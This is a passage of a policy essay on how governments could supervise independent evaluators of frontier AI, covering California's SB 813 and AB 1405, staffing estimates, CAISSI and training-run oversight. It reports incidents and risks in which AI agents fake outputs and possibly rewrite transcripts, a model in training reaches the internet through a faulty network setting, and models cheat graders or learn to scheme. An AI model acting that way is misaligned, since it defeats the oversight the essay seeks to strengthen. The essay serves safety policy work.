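An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant:

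- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable methods;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the company it assesses and free from its control in reaching conclusions.

The developer may pay the IVO directly at "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. Market rates are harder to determine for AI evaluators than for accountants, because METR and Transluce do some of their work for free and few others do comparable work. These rules also do not prevent a developer from hiring a different IVO next time.

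SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. In those procedures the agency must consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. It must also consider any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

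Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought this deadline forward to 1 May 2027. It also brought forward the opening of the register, for which Mondaq gives two dates, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also try to avoid duplication by accepting audits done for other purposes, if those audits meet its requirements. Mondaq mentions ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, as a possible source of such audits. Accepting them could save a good deal of work, but an audit of management procedures, like TÜV Rheinland's audits at PIP, can show that a company has a careful process without showing that its product is safe.

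### What the agency would learn about a poor evaluation

Larkfield, the invented IVO that approved Orrin's model after testing it only with single questions, would face a very different supervisor in California.

The state's best opportunity to prevent the mistake would come when Larkfield applied for designation, because the agency would then see Larkfield's proposed methods. An official who knew how people get around safeguards might notice that they included no long conversations with models.

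An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after it is designated. If the agency designated Larkfield in July 2027, the first report would be due in July 2028 at the earliest. The report would summarise Larkfield's standards and methods and describe relevant changes to its governance, its funding and the information in its application. Larkfield would not have to include its assessment of Orrin's model or mention that it had done one.

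SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect an IVO's files, observe its work or repeat any of its tests. If someone complained about Larkfield, the agency could investigate under AB 1405 and look at the records. But Larkfield might not have broken any rule if it had described its tests honestly and acknowledged their limits.

The agency could still suspend Larkfield's designation on the grounds that the error cast doubt on its competence, but it would not have to. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence even if Larkfield had reported the error itself. California's approach is better in this respect because it gives an evaluator less reason to conceal a mistake. However, Larkfield could continue doing covered audits after losing its designation, as long as it remained on the register.

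The Government Operations Agency would also need people who could recognise a bad evaluation. Its offices include the State Personnel Board, which makes civil-service rules, and the Office of Data and Innovation, which helps departments redesign their services, according to GovOps (2026). SB 813 appropriates no money and creates no posts for AI specialists.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield and its commission

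The first version of SB 813 was much more ambitious. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. These bodies could also have withdrawn a certificate if a model no longer met their requirements.

If someone sued the developer of a certified model over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The person suing could have tried to prove otherwise. This "rebuttable presumption" was the protection from lawsuits that Scholl objected to in Freedman's proposal. Freedman's organisation, Fathom, sponsored the bill.

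A later version replaced the presumption with a state commission, which would have designated IVOs and charged them fees to cover its costs. A further amendment removed its power to charge fees. By June 2026 the bill called for a commission of seven members, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July. Two would have come from businesses that develop or use AI, and the others from academia, civil society, labour, the Board of Accountancy and the Attorney General's office.

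The commission would have written two sets of standards, one covering compliance with state law and the other describing systems that went well beyond it. It would have reviewed the standards every year and written procedures for suspending or removing evaluators. Technology trade associations opposed the bill.

The legislature then removed the commission and its two sets of standards from SB 813, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The bill became Chapter 179 of California's statutes for 2026, although some commentary says it failed and GovBuddy's summary still describes the abandoned commission.

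The commission might not have supervised evaluators well. Its seven members could have approved standards, but reading evaluators' files takes permanent staff, and AI businesses would have held two of the seats. Still, the commission would have had to write standards for judging AI systems, and one seat would have gone to an academic expert in AI safety. The final law does not require the agency to write such standards, and it guarantees AI safety experts a place only in the working groups.

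The final law also changed how courts treat an evaluation. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. Under the first version, a certificate would have given the developer a presumption in its favour, which the hospital would have had to overcome. Under the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The hospital could argue that the audit was careless, or use an unfavourable audit against the developer.

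This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. It also gives them less reason to hire any evaluator, which SB 813 does not require them to do.

### The November recommendations

Newsom's September order also asked the Government Operations Agency to consult experts on stronger laws. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the agency had to consider requiring frontier developers to have a designated IVO on site and get their safety frameworks and risk assessments verified.

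The agency worked with four experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services, and Newsom presented the results in Washington on 18 November. The 85-page report aims, among other things, to ensure that evaluators assess risks accurately and do not put on "regulatory theater", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

Its main proposals would fill several gaps in SB 813. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. Developers would have to undergo evaluation, and the state would set minimum standards against which a supervisor could check an evaluator's conclusions.

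The evaluations would cover every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Depending on how the legislature defined these stages, the evaluations could cover models that a developer never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

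Evaluating a model during training also makes supervision harder, because the model keeps changing. Any law based on the recommendation should require developers to keep the versions that evaluators test, so that a second team can repeat the tests.

The report also recommends:

- shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees of AI companies;
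- letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refuses to contain it;
- allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI.

The faster incident reports could help the state supervise evaluators as well as developers. A serious incident soon after a favourable evaluation would give the state a reason to review the evaluator's file. The whistleblower protections might cover evaluators' staff who work inside a developer, depending on how the legislature defines a contractor.

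In a comment reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, welcomed the report's call for the state to have the power to require corrective action. This power would give California an option between a written recommendation and an emergency shutdown. Fathom found that the FRONTIER Act lacks such an option. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the idea that heavy research spending should be enough to bring a developer under the rules, regardless of its revenue. The federal bill has no such rule.

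These comments are unsurprisingly favourable, since the governor's office chose them. Neither the office's summary of the report nor CalMatters' account mentions routine re-inspection of evaluators' work. A power to revoke licences will have little effect on careless evaluators if nobody checks their work.

These are all recommendations. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised that from January he will work with them on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Congress could still override some state rules, and the June draft of the federal bill would have done so for three years.

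### State assignment and the surcharge

The November report recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer hire their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays evaluators. He found this encouraging, although these are two of the most important decisions in the design.

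Having the state assign evaluators is worth trying, since auditors in Gujarat reported far more accurately when they no longer depended on the factories for work. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all take the same measurements. Suppose California licensed six IVOs and only two could test whether a model helps people make pathogens. If one of those two had a conflict of interest with the developer, the state would have to assign the other, and the developer could easily guess that.

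The state would therefore have to match evaluators to particular risks, encourage new evaluators to enter the field, and decide how long each assignment lasts. An evaluator needs months to learn how a developer trains its models, but the longer it stays, the more familiar it becomes with the staff. A fixed term of perhaps two years, which the state could renew, would be a reasonable start.

Assigning evaluators to developers would work badly if the developers still controlled payment and access. A developer could dispute invoices or delay a dataset until the evaluator became more cooperative. The legislature would need to set the fees in advance and give assigned evaluators a legal right to the models and records they need.

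The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay evaluators. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud service that would give more people access to computing power for AI. As CalMatters describes it, the surcharge would not pay for supervision.

CalCompute might still help evaluators. METR analysed the Hugging Face transcripts using free computing from OpenAI, and who should pay for evaluators' computing remains unsettled. A public service could run models that anyone can download to check a sample of the analysis, but it could not replace access to the models that a developer controls.

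With a surcharge on evaluation fees, a developer that paid for a more thorough evaluation would also pay a larger surcharge, and a free evaluation would raise no money. A compulsory fee on all large developers, like the one that funds the accounting Board, would raise money more steadily without making thorough evaluations more expensive.

### Annual audits in Illinois and a pilot in Connecticut

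Illinois's SB 315 requires covered developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. This addresses the main weakness of California's current laws, which is that a developer can avoid scrutiny by not hiring an auditor.

Compulsory audits also make supervision more important. A developer that hires an evaluator voluntarily may want to know what is wrong with its models, but Scholl fears that one required to do so by law may only want to comply at the lowest cost. Inspection seems to have made financial auditors more careful, and it could do the same for AI evaluators.

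The Illinois requirement begins a year before California bans unregistered evaluators. If California later removed an evaluator from its register, that alone would not stop the firm from working in Illinois. The states would benefit from sharing the results of their investigations. Otherwise, a firm that lost its registration in one state could continue as before in the other.

Connecticut's limit of five approved IVOs makes close supervision more practical. A small team of officials could read every evaluation and discuss it with the evaluators. They could also ask two IVOs to assess the same model without seeing each other's results. The state would learn much more from this than from five separate sets of favourable reports, because it would show how far the conclusions depended on the choice of evaluator.

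The limit also has a drawback, because removing one of five IVOs would take away a fifth of the approved evaluators, and perhaps the only one with a particular speciality. A pilot is the right time to address this problem, before many developers depend on the same few firms.

California's two laws compare with the November recommendations as follows:

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 | November 2026 recommendations |
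|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Compulsory registration for covered audits from 2029 | Voluntary designation based on expertise and independence | State licence for IVOs |
| Choice of evaluator | Developer | Developer | Legislature to consider assignment by the state |
| Payment | Allowed unless it creates a conflict of interest | Developer may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | Left to the legislature, with a surcharge on fees for CalCompute |
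| Re-inspection | Agency may investigate alleged violations | None required | None reported |
| Revocation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Suspension or termination of the designation | Revocation for lack of independence or expertise |
| Supervising agency | Government Operations Agency, with the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Government Operations Agency, with no money or staff provided in the law | State licensing authority |

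## What a permanent government supervisor would do and what staff it needs

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 both make a government office responsible for evaluators, but neither provides money to staff it. Whether this is a serious gap depends on four claims: evaluators will sometimes fail, markets and reputation will not expose the failures in time, only government can compel access and bar an evaluator from working, and nobody can assemble these abilities after an incident. If all four are true, government needs permanent staff with money, access and legal powers.

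### Four claims behind the case for permanent staff

Auditors, certifiers and hospital accreditors have all missed serious problems, and METR would have missed the agents' faked outputs if OpenAI had not extended its visit. But AI evaluators may be better than these comparisons suggest. Many of the leading ones are small nonprofits whose staff took the work because they worry about AI, and none is known to have invented results, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Leicht writes that they have handled increasingly hard tasks "to near-universal acclaim". That acclaim is weak evidence of quality, though, because so few people can check the work. Honest researchers also make mistakes, and once laws require developers to hire evaluators, the field will attract firms that mainly want the fees.

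Outsiders sometimes notice a weak evaluation without government help. METR published enough about its methods for LessWrong users to question its choice of analysis model, and such critics may work faster than an official would. But they depend on published information, and developers restrict what some evaluators may publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Customers cannot always punish a developer for poor checks either, because some developers give little priority to selling to businesses, or even to releasing models at all. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence as an example.

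The third claim is too strong. Anthropic gave METR access by contract, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that turned evaluators away, and an industry association could expel a careless evaluator. Leicht thinks the White House could get much of what it wants just by phoning companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock-market listings by suing the government. But all of these methods depend on someone's continued consent. A developer can let a contract lapse or leave an association, and pressure from the White House works only if the company fears the consequences of refusing. If a developer refuses access, only government can take it to court for breaking a law that requires it.

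In 2026 the federal government had to find expertise quickly after Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the think tank IFP, the White House hastily formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

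A quick response is possible, since METR began its investigation at OpenAI on the evening the two reached an agreement. METR had no legal power to demand data, but it could start so quickly because it already employed people who understood the models. Government could also keep outside experts on call, but it could not pass a law on access or vet people to handle secret material in the week after an incident.

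According to Lau and colleagues, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that House members launched in November plans to use its members' contacts in industry and government to find out what caused an incident. Those contacts may give Congress a quick explanation, but they cannot make a developer hand over a transcript.

The argument therefore supports giving the supervisor permanent legal powers and enough permanent staff who understand the evaluators' work to use those powers well. It does not show that all the experts must be government employees.

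### The supervisor's seven jobs

| Job | What it involves | Main staff | Secure access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit evaluators | Checking their independence, staff and proposed methods | Technical experts and lawyers | Rarely |
| Set methods | Deciding what an evaluation must establish and which records to keep | Technical experts | Sometimes, to try out a method |
| Receive reports | Reading them for omissions and comparing them with earlier ones | Technical experts | Rarely |
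| Sample and repeat work | Choosing evaluations in secret and running some tests again | Technical and security experts | Always |
| Investigate complaints | Interviewing staff and obtaining drafts and messages | Lawyers and investigators, with technical help | Sometimes |
| Discipline evaluators | Issuing warnings and fines, suspending or revoking licences, defending appeals | Lawyers | Rarely |
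| Arrange a replacement | Finding a qualified evaluator and transferring the work | Technical experts and lawyers | Yes, for the new evaluator |

Most of these jobs, including some that look clerical, require technical experts. The report by Larkfield, the invented evaluator, would have looked complete to anyone who did not know how people get around safeguards.

Setting methods is difficult because evaluators will aim to meet the letter of any precise rule. If the supervisor required 3,000 prompts, evaluators would write 3,000, perhaps easy ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting durable goals and letting practices change. For example, a rule could require evaluators to show that a determined user with a week to spare cannot defeat the safeguards, and let them decide how. The supervisor would then have to judge whether each evaluator had shown this, which takes better staff than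 checking compliance with a rigid rule.

To repeat tests, the supervisor needs a secure place to use the model and must keep its questions from the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that in biology, even the questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish. Some staff would need security clearances, which can take months to obtain.

Legislators seem to have thought least about how the supervisor would replace a suspended evaluator. If it suspended Larkfield in the middle of a long training run, another firm would have to take over while the training continued. That firm would need expert staff, equipment, and access to Larkfield's files, and it could have no financial ties to the developer. BF Borgers' clients at least had a large profession to choose from when they needed another auditor. A supervisor of AI evaluators should name a substitute for each assignment in advance and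 be able to send in its own staff for the first few weeks, because it will hesitate to suspend anyone if no replacement is ready.

### How many people supervision might take

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems of inspection, eight of them American, to see when government inspects companies itself and when it leaves the work to private firms. Government tended to be more involved when the risks were uncertain and could seriously harm outsiders, when a company's claims were costly to verify, and when inspectors needed sensitive information. It also tended to be more involved in industries dominated by a few companies. Public officials do much of the inspection in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, while private firms do most of it for company accounts and radio equipment.

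Stein and colleagues use this pattern to divide the oversight of AI between private firms and government. Private firms could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. Government would accredit these firms and penalise bad work. For the most critical risks, such as those to national security, government or experts it appointed would take part directly in tests that require access to a model's internal workings.

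Stein and colleagues compared government involvement in nine systems but did not measure whether any of them worked. Aviation ranks near the top for involvement, yet the FAA certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. The paper's more useful observation is that in several industries, officials learned from years of access to companies, wrote better guidelines, and then gradually passed the auditing to private firms. The United States is starting with private firms in AI, so its officials may have to supervise methods they have never used.

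To estimate staffing roughly, Stein and colleagues counted the American officials who do this work in each industry, then scaled the numbers to an industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

| Field | Officials | Scaled to $25 billion | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
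| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio equipment | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing if the risks remained high and a few companies still dominated. They call the figures a first, simplistic estimate, and some are very weak. The nuclear figure, for instance, is a few dozen people multiplied by a large factor because the market for nuclear cybersecurity is tiny. Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of auditing work, since a developer may double its sales without releasing more models.

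The accounting figure, by contrast, is too low because it counts two posts at the SEC and omits the accounting Board's 864 staff. Including them would raise the scaled figure to about 150. This correction matters more than the others because, of the industries in the table, accounting has the arrangement closest to a supervisor of private evaluators.

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people it would take to audit one advanced model within one to three years if the risks were high. They estimated that having experts try to misuse the model would take 10 to 100 people for a month, and that judging all the evidence from the model's evaluations would take 3 to 20 people for a month.

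These answers allow an estimate of a supervisor's workload. Suppose it oversees the evaluations of 18 important models a year, reads all the evidence, and repeats one month-long test on four of the models. The reading would take 54 to 360 person-months and the tests 40 to 400, which together would require 8 to 63 full-time technical staff. Even if lawyers, investigators, security staff and managers doubled that number, the office would have fewer than 130 people, far fewer than the accounting Board. The office could need more people if developers released models more often or if each model needed several kinds of repeat test.

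Stein and colleagues found that agencies overseeing private auditors can employ more generalists, who check the auditors and their procedures. Relying on generalists would be risky for AI at first, because there are few settled procedures to check. The FAA's experience also suggests that an agency loses technical judgement when others do all the technical work.

### What Washington, London and Brussels have now

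The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's main group of experts on frontier models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which CAISSI received $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

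IFP puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

The administration has requested $27 million for the centre for 2027. IFP thinks the centre would need $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. About $38 million of that would be for developing and running tests and monitoring progress in AI. The rest would cover costs such as recruiting researchers, negotiating international standards, computing and administration. None of the $84 million is for supervising private evaluators, so a supervisor would need its own money even if Congress granted the full amount.

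Congress has shown some interest in paying more. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish the centre in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew it because he could not tell how much the centre would need, according to FedScoop. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

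The centre has also lost two directors. The administration dismissed one within days of hiring him in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the next resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It can test models but has no legal power to make developers provide them or to discipline evaluators.

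The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded than the American centre. The Associated Press reports that the centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the institute's yearly budget, which would therefore be about $80 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as the UK. In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, probably enough to repeat evaluators' tests. But it too needs developers' agreement to access unreleased models, and it does not license or discipline evaluators.

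Of the three, the EU's AI Office has the strongest powers over developers, but it has no direct powers over the evaluators they hire. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, but they also work on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act.

The United States could not make CAISI the supervisor without changing it first. The UK has the technical staff but would have to pass a law, and the EU would have to extend to AI evaluators the powers it already has over other certifiers.

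### A supervisor outside the civil service

Brundage and colleagues would make the supervisor a nonprofit with public powers, modelled on the accounting Board. It would write basic standards for evaluators, inspect their work, accredit them, and fine them or withdraw accreditation for serious violations. The government would have final approval of its standards. They would draw most of its board members, or at least a significant number, from outside the AI and auditing industries.

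A good reason to consider a nonprofit is that it could pay staff more than the ordinary federal scale allows without needing an exception to civil-service rules. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of that scale, and IFP expects senior researchers to need more. A nonprofit would still struggle to match what the developers pay.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest two ways to measure evaluators' work. A second evaluator with equal access could repeat an audit, or two evaluators could judge the same evidence independently, so that the supervisor could see how often they agree. Agreement would be reassuring only if the two used different methods, because evaluators who trained together may make the same mistake.

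Creating a permanent supervisor requires legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent watchdogs that report on the quality of audits at least every quarter. A watchdog could read published reports and embarrass a careless evaluator, but it could not inspect the evaluator's files. If developers provided most of the money, the watchdog would also have the same conflict of interest as the evaluators.

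### Alternatives and the officials they still need

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets." Government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better ways of achieving those results. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in current versions of this idea, developers usually choose and pay the firms that certify them.

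Assigning the firms could solve that problem, but government would still have to judge how well the private regulators work. It can judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes. It cannot wait for an engineered pandemic to judge a regulator of frontier AI, so it would have to examine the regulator's methods instead. A regulatory market for frontier AI therefore needs almost as many public experts as the supervisor described above.

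AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would examine the models before setting a price. An insurer that relied on a careless evaluator would lose its own money. An insurer with many clients also gains from precautions that no single client would pay for. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance, where a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours' houses and one company may insure them all.

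A related proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make developers share the cost of one another's catastrophes. The developers might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, and would have a reason to watch each other's safety practices.

Insurance is promising for frequent, moderate losses, but much less so for a catastrophe. If the law requires $10 billion of cover, the insurer pays $10 billion whether the damage is $10 billion or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. The insurer also pays only when someone can show which model caused the harm. Insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a price, and some have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

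CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents, a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, and government licences for independent verifiers. Insurance would thus add a useful private check, but government would still have to supervise evaluators. Officials would also have to make sure that insurers could pay claims and that developers did not insure themselves through companies they own.

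An industry self-regulator would need fewer officials. Developers would agree on minimum standards and appoint evaluators to check them, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, oversees American brokers. Leicht thinks evaluators could work well under such a body if government guided it. But he reports that many observers expect it either never to form or to have weak powers and standards watered down by companies sceptical of safety. American auditors' self-regulation before Enron is a bad precedent. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to their regulator, and the SEC reviews its rules. An AI equivalent would need a similar law, plus a small public office with the expertise to reject weak standards.

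Evaluators could also check one another. This requires the least work from government, because private firms still do the technical work, but someone must choose the pairs, make sure both evaluators get equal access, and decide what happens when they disagree. A dozen officials might be able to do this. They would also need to repeat a few of the reviews themselves, in case firms were too lenient with one another.

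Government could instead evaluate the models directly, which would avoid the evaluators' commercial ties. With so few frontier developers, the number of evaluations might be manageable. But direct evaluation would probably take the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues have in mind, and Leicht doubts that officials would learn as much as private evaluators do. He writes that if government experts joined a developer's internal chat, "the channel would go quiet". Direct evaluation may work best for the few dangers that government has secret knowledge about, such as nuclear weapons, and elsewhere as a check on private evaluators.

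### Who supervises the supervisor

If evaluators need a supervisor because they may be careless or captured, the supervisor needs one for the same reason, and so does whoever supervises the supervisor. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the design of institutions, discussed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He thought the chain of guardians could end with people who care enough about the rules themselves to step in when others break them.

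KPMG's theft of inspection plans came to light when one of its own partners reported it. A supervisor needs staff who would do the same, and it has to make speaking up safer for them by letting them take a disagreement outside the agency and keep their jobs afterwards.

Evaluators and Congress can also check the supervisor. Evaluators who think it has treated them unfairly can go to court or publish their side. Congress can ask why the supervisor ignored a critical report, provided that Congress knows the report exists. None of these bodies has to be more trustworthy than the others, but at least one must be willing to object and able to see the evidence.

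That becomes harder if the White House controls the supervisor. It could order the supervisor to suspend an evaluator whose report embarrassed a friendly developer, or to repeatedly inspect a company the president dislikes. The supervisor could also protect a developer by leaving a report unread, which would be even harder to detect. Leicht acknowledges the danger in his own plan for government by telephone, which he says trades one objectionable concentration of power for another.

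CAISSI has already moved closer to the president's staff. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally.

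Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. No public evidence so far shows that anyone has changed a finding, but changes will be hard to detect while the centre publishes so little.

Like Trump's opponents, the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, is concerned about political turnover. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that the centre should carry out the administration's priorities but also have protection for its mission when power changes hands.

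Fixed terms for the supervisor's leaders may not provide that protection, since the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected members of the accounting Board from dismissal. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the supervisor's board members, but the US government is unlikely to give foreign governments such power over American evaluators.

Simpler safeguards would make interference easier to see. The law could require the supervisor to publish its reasons for every suspension, let evaluators challenge a suspension quickly in court, and require evaluators to send their reports to both the supervisor and a congressional committee. A compulsory fee like the accounting Board's would protect the supervisor's budget only if the White House could not block the money.

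## Whether evaluators are easier to supervise than training runs

A government with the staff and powers to supervise evaluators could instead supervise training runs directly. Leicht prefers that it supervise evaluators, partly because he considers this "a bit easier", but he gives no argument for that claim. He is probably right that an evaluator's independence and records are easier to check than a training run. His claim is less convincing when the supervisor has to decide whether the evaluator's conclusion was correct, because that can take the same access and skill as studying the training run.

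### What supervising a training run involves

A frontier model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated environments and automated graders score the results. A run can last months, and the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.

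A supervisor of training runs would have to know that a run was happening and whether it needed supervision. Developers train many models at once, most of them small. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued with smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Even a developer can misjudge which work needs monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its frontier training runs and its internal use of frontier models, but the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

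A developer's own figures may not be enough to establish how capable a model has become. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

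The supervisor would also have to follow changes to the training. Apollo Research's *we need 3rd party training run assessments* describes this work in unusual detail, though Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do such assessments itself. Suppose a model cheats its grader so often that it stops learning anything useful. The developer can reasonably repair the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add examples that discourage cheating. But if staff make a change every time the model's written reasoning looks alarming, they may end up teaching it to write reassuring reasoning. An inspector who saw only the final training data could miss this, so Apollo wants developers to record what staff noticed and how they responded. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much training pressure of this kind is acceptable.

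Another task is to test checkpoints during the training run. A model that is learning to deceive its graders may at first write out its plan, because deceiving them is new and difficult, and later do it without writing anything down. Apollo's post puts the chance of something like this at more than 50%, with scheming detectable at some point in training but much harder to find in the finished model, though it stresses how uncertain this is. A developer could run an evaluator's tests on its checkpoints and send back the results, but evaluators learn more if they can question the checkpoints themselves and follow up on strange answers.

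Someone must also decide when to stop a run, sometimes very quickly. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

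A government office could hardly keep up with this, but it could check that the alarms work and that staff act on them. It could also help decide whether a paused run should resume. OpenAI took 11 days to make that decision in September, and officials might manage that pace.

All of this exposes trade secrets. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as a model's design. An inspector can study bulk data on the developer's computers, which can limit how much of it leaves the company. But once she learns the design, the developer can only rely on her promise of confidentiality. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. This would reduce the risk to the developer, but an inspector who sees a small part of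 a run may miss a problem elsewhere in it.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers could make a supervisor's work easier by explaining in advance why they think a run is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare something similar before reinforcement learning begins.

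OpenAI's proposal has three main parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The developer checks that its tasks and graders do not reward cheating. It keeps the model contained, and tests the containment by having checkpoints of frontier models attack it. It also monitors the run with a system that can alert a person and pause training, and it keeps transcripts that nobody can alter.

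Under safety principles proposed by OpenAI, several senior managers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each be able to veto a training run, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Staff should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data for another model.

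These records would also help an outside supervisor. METR was unsure whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack had rewritten their transcripts, and unalterable transcripts could have settled the question. A record of objections would show whether managers had overruled a worried colleague, as FAA managers overruled their specialists.

But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full adoption would be a huge improvement on current practice but still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wants developers to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would help a supervisor, because failed attempts are early warnings and a developer may be tempted not to report them.

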